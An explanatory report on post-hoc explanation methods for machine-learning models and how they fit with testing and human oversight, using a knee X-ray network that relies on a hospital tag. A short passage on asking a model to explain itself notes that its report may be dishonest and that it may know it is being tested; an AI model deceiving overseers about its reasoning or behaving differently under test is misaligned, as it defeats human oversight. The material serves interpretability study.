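# How post-hoc explanation methods fit into testing and human oversight of AI systems

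## What post-hoc explanation, testing and human oversight mean

A post-hoc explanation is an account of how a trained machine-learning model behaves, produced by a separate method after training. It may be a heat map laid over an X-ray, a ranking of the inputs that mattered most, or a sentence describing what a language model is computing. Developers, auditors and regulators use these explanations alongside two older safeguards, testing a system before release and assigning people to oversee it in use. How much explanations add depends on which problems testing and oversight already catch.

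### A network that detects arthritis from a hospital tag

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a neural network, ready for use in a hospital, that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a tag the hospital puts on its images. The tag is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. If most of the arthritic knees in the training data came from the hospital that uses the tag, a network that detects the tag will be right most of the time, even if it has learned nothing about joints.

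The engineer is hypothetical, but networks do learn to recognise where medical images come from. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that could identify the clinical centre behind a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, in a dataset where patients and their outcomes differed between centres. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can affect diagnosis, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients from these two by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network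 trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from them and 0.815 on images from the third hospital system, in Indiana.

Some of that drop could have come from other differences between the hospitals, so Zech and colleagues resampled the data to control the disease rate. With equal rates at the two training hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 in Indiana. When they strengthened the link between hospital and disease by setting the rates at 9.9% and 0.1%, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana.

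The engineer's test set can reveal very little if it comes from the same source as the training data, because the tag predicts arthritis there too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. A model could use the shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or the position in the picture, and a test set built like the training set cannot show which rule it uses. A test set with objects of random size exposes the pixel-counting rule. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review of 33 studies that predict how knee arthritis will progress, found that 97% trained on the same dataset and only 27% tested their models on outside data.

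A heat map might do better, since it could highlight the tag. But the engineer would have to compute it for an X-ray that carries the tag, then recognize the bright corner as a defect rather than clutter. The heat map may also be incomplete. Heat maps from Zech and colleagues' hospital-detecting network did highlight a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image. Yet in a sample of 100 X-rays, an average of 36 of the image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the marker would have left many other cues.

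The reviewing doctor, by contrast, knows knees, and if they read the X-ray independently they can catch a healthy joint that the network has flagged because of its tag. When the tag and the disease occur together, the output is correct and the doctor has nothing to overrule. The pattern becomes visible only if somebody collects the doctor's corrections and sorts them by hospital. Experts can miss such cues until they look for them. Zech and colleagues' network separated Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones perfectly, and the researchers learned why only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one set of images had been stored with inverted colours.

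### What counts as a post-hoc explanation

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, give linear regression and small decision trees as examples of these intrinsically interpretable models. A person can follow every step of a tree that checks the width of the joint space and then looks for bone spurs, but can't read a procedure like that from the millions of parameters in ResNet-50, the image network in the knee case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to ordinary training, which rewards only correct predictions and so doesn't require any human-readable variable to be connected to the output. Post-hoc methods can still succeed on such a model, but its training doesn't guarantee that they will.

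Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define an explanation as a second, simpler model of the original model. They argue that if it matched the original exactly, the original would no longer be opaque, so every such explanation is either inaccurate or of unknown accuracy. This argument works well against methods that fit a simpler model, but less well against methods that calculate scores from the network's own gradients (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly). For gradient methods, the doubt is whether the score means what the reader thinks it means.

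In this report, a "post-hoc" explanation is one produced after a model has been trained. Some writers, including McDermid and colleagues, also use the phrase for explanations produced after a particular prediction. In the sense used here, a regulator can receive a post-hoc explanation before the system is used on its first patient.

Documentation, such as a model card that briefly summarizes a model's purpose, data and test results, describes how people built and tested a system but doesn't trace how an output arises. It can be more useful than a post-hoc explanation. A table showing which hospital supplied the arthritic knees could point the engineer towards the tag before she opened any heat maps. McDermid and colleagues add that explanation methods are descriptive. They can show that a feature influences a model, but the people who chose the data and the design have to judge whether it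 should.

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called chain of thought, is part of the model's output, not the result of a separate method that examined the model. Although it comes before the answer, the answer may not depend on it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last point before the written reasoning began. On most tasks, these classifiers predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. Shifting the activations along the direction the classifier had found often flipped the answer, which is evidence that the early signal helps cause the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, recommend written reasoning for communication and monitoring but object to treating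 it as an explanation without further checks.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as a heat map for one patient's knee, while a global explanation concerns the model as a whole. McDermid and colleagues compared two networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. A feature-importance method showed that one gave almost no weight to age, gender and ethnicity, while the other gave more to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first is fairer, since a model can ignore a protected characteristic and still be biased. Still, the comparison revealed a difference that a regulator could ask about, which the accuracy figures did not. For complex models, local methods are far more common than global ones.

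### Testing, access and oversight

Ordinary testing measures performance on held-out examples that resemble the training data. For example, the engineer runs the network on a thousand unseen X-rays from the same hospitals and counts the errors. Robustness testing uses inputs that are altered, unusual or designed to cause errors. She might erase the tag from X-rays of arthritic knees, paste it onto X-rays of healthy ones, or test X-rays from a hospital that has never used the tag.

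How far anyone can test or explain a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the following kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can examine | In the knee case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run the same knee with and without the tag |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | Compare those activations for tagged and untagged images |
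| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to retrain | Compute a gradient heat map, or search automatically for small changes that flip the output |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Count the arthritic knees from each hospital |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the required minimum, because its results reflect how the system behaves and the same audit still works after the developer changes the model's design. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is not enough. There are too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. For example, an auditor would have to think of the tag before running the tag experiment. Some explanation methods don't require white-box access, because they work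 by varying the inputs and watching the outputs.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. This requires enough understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. A radiologist who corrects the AI-generated report for one patient is exercising real-time oversight. A designer who tracks the system's performance across many patients and retrains it when performance drifts is exercising systemic oversight. Only the designer is well placed to notice that errors cluster at one hospital. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

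Layered assurance means relying on several different checks, so that one may catch what another misses. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes how AI developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, an approach it calls "defence-in-depth". For the knee network, the layers might be a test at an outside hospital, a run with the tags erased and a monthly review of doctors' corrections. Layers help only to the extent that they have different weaknesses. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found chest X-ray models that owed most of their performance to shortcuts, and warned that the same shortcuts can be present in outside hospitals' data. When they are, an external test can pass a model that should have failed.

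### Four uses of an explanation

People use explanations for at least four purposes, and the evidence that they work differs sharply from one purpose to another, so there is no single answer to whether explanations work.

One use of post-hoc explanations in testing is to find a fault that nobody suspects. An engineer looks through heat maps for anything odd. Adebayo and colleagues designed their experiment around this task, and the methods they tested did poorly at it.

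Confirming a suspected fault is a much narrower task. Someone has told the engineer about the tag, so she picks tagged X-rays, generates an explanation of the "arthritis" output for each and looks at the corner where the tag appears. She can also check the result with little effort by erasing the tag and running the network again.

A third use of explanations is to help a doctor with a patient waiting decide whether to accept one output. An explanation succeeds here if it leads the doctor to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A heat map centred on the joint may look reassuring but still mislead. *Mask of Truth*, a study of eye photographs, points out that a model can focus on the correct region but use the wrong feature within it.

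The most demanding use is to support a claim that the network has no serious fault, an assurance that a hospital buying it would want. One heat map that highlights a tag can be enough to start an investigation, but no number of unremarkable heat maps rules out a cue that the method cannot display or that the chosen images lack. Removing one cue does not show that the network is free of faults either. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* reports on models that "predicted" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, with surprising accuracy and no medical basis. The models used cues such as differences in X-ray equipment and site markers, and when the researchers blocked one cue, the models learned another.

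### A short history

Much of the current toolkit dates from the mid-2010s, when researchers published LIME, which perturbs an input and fits a simple model to the results, and Grad-CAM, which draws heat maps from a network's gradients. DARPA, the US military's research agency, formulated its explainable-AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme manager's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), list questions that users would ask a system, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme also set out to develop models that were easier to explain, but Afroogh and colleagues argue that it brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left interpretable designs as an afterthought. They argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, played a similar role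 by creating a "right to explanation" that made explainability a compliance matter for companies. Language models then shifted researchers' attention from inputs to internal states. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to label. Newer tools describe an internal state in words, and are trained according to how well the original state can be reconstructed from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this tests whether a description identifies the state, and that a description can pass without explaining why the model answered as it did.

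## What the main explanation methods compute

Two explanations of the same output can differ and both be correct, because their methods compute different quantities. Suppose a toy model receives two features of an X-ray, a lesion and a hospital tag, and outputs 1 if either is present and 0 if neither is. The X-ray to explain has both, so the output is 1. Many methods also measure each feature's contribution against a baseline input, which here is an X-ray with neither feature, for which the output is 0.

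The simplest way to score a feature is to remove it and measure how far the output falls. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an input contains a lesion, a tag, or both, and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero, even though removing both would change the output to 0. The scores are calculated correctly, but they only measure the effect of removing one feature while keeping all the others.

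### Scores for parts of the input

An explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output is a feature attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that removes features in many random combinations. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes copies with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

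Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

f is the model being explained, z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input the copy keeps. The weight π(z) shrinks as z gets further from the original input, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the explanation short, for example by allowing only ten patches.

The toy case has only four possible copies. Suppose LIME fits a linear model with a constant term to all four, using each once. The original has weight 1, each copy missing one feature has weight w, and the copy missing both has weight w², the pattern LIME's usual weighting formula produces. Each feature then scores w/(1 + w), which is 1/2 if all four copies count equally and 0.2 if w is 1/4. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach zero, the same result as removing one feature at a time. The user chooses the width of the neighbourhood,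 and the model doesn't determine which width is right.

The user also chooses the parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can explain it, because the sepia tone isn't in any particular patch. When the parts suit the problem, the output can be very readable. Their classifier to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on held-out examples, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

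Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The procedure starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output rises when each one arrives. It then averages each feature's contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, n is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the toy model, whichever of the lesion and the tag comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 1/2.

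Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the SHAP method on Shapley values. They proved that, among explanations consisting of a starting value plus one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The starting value and scores must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change to the model increases that feature's contribution or leaves it the same.

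The proof doesn't define what it means for a feature to be missing, and most models can't run on an incomplete input. SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing features might have taken. This makes the starting value the average output over the data, which changes the scores. If half of all X-rays show a lesion and half carry a tag, independently of each other, the toy model's average output is 3/4. That leaves 1/4 to divide between the two features, so each scores 1/8 instead of 1/2, although the model and the X-ray are the same.

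SHAP scores are also harder to interpret when features tend to occur together. Suppose a model uses only the tag, but in the data every tagged X-ray shows a lesion and no untagged one does. Learning that there is a lesion raises the expected output as much as learning that there is a tag, so SHAP's definition gives the two equal scores. Lundberg and Lee also describe a common shortcut, treating the features as independent when filling in missing values. With this shortcut, the lesion scores zero. SHAP's definition measures what a feature reveals about the output, while the shortcut comes closer to measuring what the model uses. A user who sees only a bar chart labelled "SHAP" can't tell which calculation produced it.

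Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every combination of features, and 20 features have over a million combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear model to the results, as LIME does. It replaces LIME's distance weights with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

With white-box access, a user can work from gradients instead. The input gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. If both features in the toy model vary smoothly between 0 and 1, we can write the output as lesion + tag − lesion × tag. The slope is then 1 − tag with respect to the lesion and 1 − lesion with respect to the tag, so both slopes are zero when both features are fully present.

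Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, identify this as a general weakness of gradients. A network's output can rise as a feature appears and then level off, so that the slope at the final input is zero even though the feature made a difference. Their method, integrated gradients, moves from the baseline to the input in small steps, like fading in an X-ray from a black image, and averages the gradients along the way:

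IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy model, the slope for each feature falls steadily from 1 to 0 along this path, so each feature gets a score of 1/2.

This matches the Shapley values, but the two methods can also give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is always the smaller one along the path, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

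The scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so the total can be used to check the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference, and advise adding steps if it is further off. This check doesn't detect a poor baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For images they use black, but note that random noise would also qualify. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so with a black baseline a completely black pixel always scores zero. This could matter for knee images, where the gap between the bones is one of the darker areas and a narrow gap is a sign of arthritis.

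### The smallest change that alters the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that tells a customer with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. To find such a change, they search for a new input x′ that makes the following as small as possible:

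λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′, and d measures the distance between the original input and the new one. The search repeats with increasingly large values of λ, which put more weight on reaching the target, until the output is close enough to y′.

For the toy X-ray, the smallest change that brings the output to 0 is to remove both features. Since removing only one isn't enough, each must be sufficient without the other, which can't be inferred from the Shapley values. A second toy model that outputs 1 only if the lesion *and* the tag are present also has Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 for this X-ray, because whichever feature is added second gets all the credit.

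| Calculation, for an X-ray with both features | Lesion or tag | Lesion and tag |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 each | 1 each |
| LIME | Between 0 and 1/2 each, depending on the neighbourhood | Between 1/2 and 1 each |
| Shapley values, with neither feature in the baseline | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Input gradient | 0 each | 1 each |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Smallest change that gives 0 | Remove both | Remove either |

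All of these are correct answers to different questions. But the difference between the two models matters a great deal to a hospital, because a tag on a healthy knee is enough to produce a positive result with the first model but not with the second. An engineer who computes only Shapley values or integrated gradients for this X-ray cannot tell which model she has.

A counterfactual depends on what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grades and score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They then searched for the smallest changes to these inputs that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. One Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 28 had a below-average prediction. When they measured the size of a change by summing the squared differences,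 the search proposed a grade-point average of 5.3, which is impossible on the usual four-point scale, and an LSAT score of 28.9. Grades span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an impossible change in grades counted as small. Their preferred measure divides each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. With this measure, the search left the student's grades unchanged and raised the LSAT score to 33.5. Both searches also changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the network was using race.

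The search treats features as independent, so it can propose a change in income without a change of job. Wachter and colleagues defend this by arguing that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to the public. The result describes how the model would respond to different data, so a customer who takes it as advice may find that they can't change one thing without changing another. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, because the smallest change may not be one that a person can make.

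### Concepts and training examples

Pixel scores are hard to use when the question is about a concept such as "bone spurs" or "stripes". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) for such questions. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The user then records the network's activations for both sets at one layer and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations for the striped pictures.

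For each zebra picture x, TCAV then calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

a(x) is the picture's activations at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. A score of 0.8 means moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for 80% of the pictures. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a network that barely responds to stripes can have the same TCAV score as one that depends on them.

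Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against chance results, but the concept is still whatever the chosen pictures have in common. For example, when they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, probably because the CEO photographs showed suits and ties. The method is global, meaning that it concerns a whole class of inputs, and it can test only concepts that somebody has thought of.

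Training-point ranking traces an output back to the data. The direct way to find out how much a training example matters is to remove it, retrain the model and see what happens, but nobody can afford to do that for every example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how the model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more, and then how that shift would affect the loss, or error, on the input in question:

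I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The training example is z, the input to explain is t, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which reflects how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. With n training examples and an influence score of I, removing z changes the loss on t by roughly −I/n. Koh and Liang tested this on images of handwritten digits by removing influential examples and retraining. For a simple classifier, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. The derivation assumes that training has reached the single best set of parameters. This isn't generally true of neural networks, but Koh and Liang found that the estimates were still informative for them.

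A training example's influence depends on more than how closely it resembles the test example. In Koh and Liang's digit task, some training images of a 7 made the model less confident that a test image was a 7, because the model treated the two as very different. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the method to language models and reverses the sign of the scores to make them easier to read, so a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

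For the lesion-or-tag model, this kind of explanation can't be computed until somebody specifies the training data. For a real network that reads knee X-rays, the ranking might put several tagged images from one hospital near the top, but the user would still have to notice what they have in common.

### Reading a language model's activations

Many explanation tools for language models start with the model's activations, because these can encode things that appear in neither the input nor the output. Each activation is a long list of numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, because the model seems to represent more features than the list has numbers, and the features overlap.

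A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation h from just a few of them:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The dᵢ are the directions, b is a constant, and most of the strengths aᵢ are zero for any given activation. A typical training objective adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the total size of the strengths, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations accurately from few directions. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, this objective doesn't reward directions that people can understand. After training, a person or another language model labels a direction by looking at the texts where it is most active and writing down what those texts have in common, then tests the label by how well it predicts the direction's activity on other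 text.

A user who reads "deception: 4.2" therefore sees a number that the autoencoder calculated and a word that somebody chose. The dictionary also depends on choices made in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists among the known problems duplicate features, features that split into several, and features that differ when researchers repeat the training from another random start.

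Natural-language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of the activation. The other copy, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from this description. It keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

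Training has two stages:

1. **A warm start on summaries.** The researchers cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation at the end of each. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. For a passage of Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude's list began with the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.
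2. **Joint training on reconstruction.** The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the verbaliser's reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward descriptions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions to reduce its own error. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from the writing style it learned in the warm start.

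The quantity that both halves work to reduce is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

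Joint training takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. Outside researchers can train smaller versions. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one for Qwen3-8B that reads activations from layer 24 and trains for 500 rounds, with eight candidate descriptions per activation.

The objective doesn't require the descriptions to be in English or to be true. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction continued to improve. The warm start and the style penalty keep the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain invented details, and they look for recurring themes instead of single claims.

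An activation oracle answers a question that the user asks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the example of a model trained to play a game in which it hints at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The researchers copy the model's activations into a prompt for the oracle, which is a fine-tuned copy of the original model, and ask about the word. The prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholders and the question. At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the copied activation v is added to the oracle's own activation h:

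h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the copied activation the same magnitude as the oracle's own, so that activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

The oracle learns from questions with known answers. Some, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", are about a system prompt (the hidden instructions given to a model). Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive, or require the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

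*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines a verbaliser as a tool whose text depends only on the activation, and an oracle as one whose answer also depends on a question. An oracle can be more direct, but its user has to know what to ask, and the question may suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. A correct answer could then reveal nothing that a person couldn't have learned by reading the conversation.

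### Asking the model itself

The easiest method is to ask a language model why it gave its answer, which requires no tools or special access. The model writes this explanation after its answer, unlike written reasoning, which comes before.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about a model's explanations of itself, using the example of asking a model whether it knew that it was being tested. The model can reread the whole conversation when it answers and make connections that it had not made when it first responded. Its report may also be dishonest. The researchers speculate that a verbaliser is less able to add its own inferences because it receives only a single activation. Barez and colleagues' survey treats self-explanation as a research direction in its own right and sets out procedures for validating models' reports about themselves.

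Such an account can mislead even when every word is accurate. In the lesion-or-tag case, a model asked about the X-ray might reply that there is a lesion. The lesion is there and would have been enough to produce the output, but the reply leaves out the tag.

### Access, questions and choices

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) sorts post-hoc methods by whether they are local or global, and by whether they work on any model or only on certain types. The access a method requires and the decisions it leaves open also matter to a user choosing one. For example, someone who wants to confirm that a network relies on a hospital tag has to supply the tag in a form that depends on the method. Adebayo and colleagues explain that feature attribution and training-point ranking need an input that carries the tag, while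 TCAV needs the tag as a concept.

| Method | Access needed | Question answered | Choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Black-box | Which simple model best imitates this one near the input? | Neighbourhood, how to divide the input, length of the explanation |
| Shapley values and SHAP | Black-box, plus example data for SHAP | How much does each feature add to the output, averaged over all orders? | Baseline input or example data, treatment of related features |
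| Input gradient | White-box | How fast does the output change with each part of the input? | Which output to explain |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | How does the change from baseline to input divide among the features along a straight path? | Baseline input, number of steps |
| Counterfactual | Black-box, though gradients speed up the search | What is the smallest change that would give a different output? | Distance measure, target output, which features may change |
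| TCAV | White-box | For what share of a class would a small move towards the concept raise the class score? | Concept set, random set, layer |
| Influence functions | White-box, plus the training data | Which training examples, if removed, would most change the loss on this input? | Input to explain, approximations used |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | Which learned features are active, and how strongly? | Layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty, labels |
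| Natural-language autoencoder | White-box | Which text lets a trained partner rebuild this activation? | Layer, position in the text, warm-start summaries |
| Activation oracle | White-box | How does a trained reader answer this question about the activations? | Wording of the question, layer, positions in the text |
| The model's own account | Black-box | What reason does the model give when asked? | Wording of the question |

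## Whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what drives the model's output. A method can follow its formula correctly and still mislead people about what drives the output if they take a score to mean more than the formula measures. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and point out that researchers often confuse the two.

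### Plausibility, stability and accuracy

Suppose a hospital adds a second network that writes a one-sentence explanation for each knee X-ray, and trains it on radiologists' sentences. The second network will learn to write "the joint space is narrow" when the output is "arthritis", even if the first network was reacting to the hospital tag. The explanation would then be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about text generators of this kind. They think a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

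A faithful explanation can also look wrong to an expert. Suppose a model estimates bone density from the brightness of the bone, which also depends on the exposure of the X-ray. The model can correct for exposure by subtracting the brightness of an empty corner of the image. The corner has no connection with the patient's bones, so a radiologist who sees it highlighted may suspect a fault, even though using it improves the estimate. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls features like this suppressor variables, and lists Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give them weight. The paper presents this as a problem, which it is for a reader who wants to learn about the disease, but the weight is correct for a reader who wants to learn about the model.

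Expert approval is therefore a poor test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that if people understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they wouldn't need the explanation.

A stable explanation method gives similar explanations in similar cases, but it isn't necessarily faithful. A method that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable but gives users no information about the model. Instability is also hard to interpret. *Signal or noise?* compared accurate networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in the random seed for their training. Their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks could have learned different ways to do the task, in which case faithful maps should differ too, or they could have learned the same way and the maps were unreliable.

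Some explanations are small models, and users can check how often their outputs match the original model's. A high match rate doesn't make the explanation faithful. If every tagged X-ray in the data shows a lesion and no untagged one does, a small model that detects lesions will give the same output on every image as a network that detects tags, but it will describe the wrong mechanism.

### When methods disagree

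People often have several explanations of the same output and must choose one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all knew that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the output up or down. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

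Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six methods disagreed on four datasets. On records of criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was worse for news articles, where each word is a feature. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. Photographs gave mixed results. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the input.)

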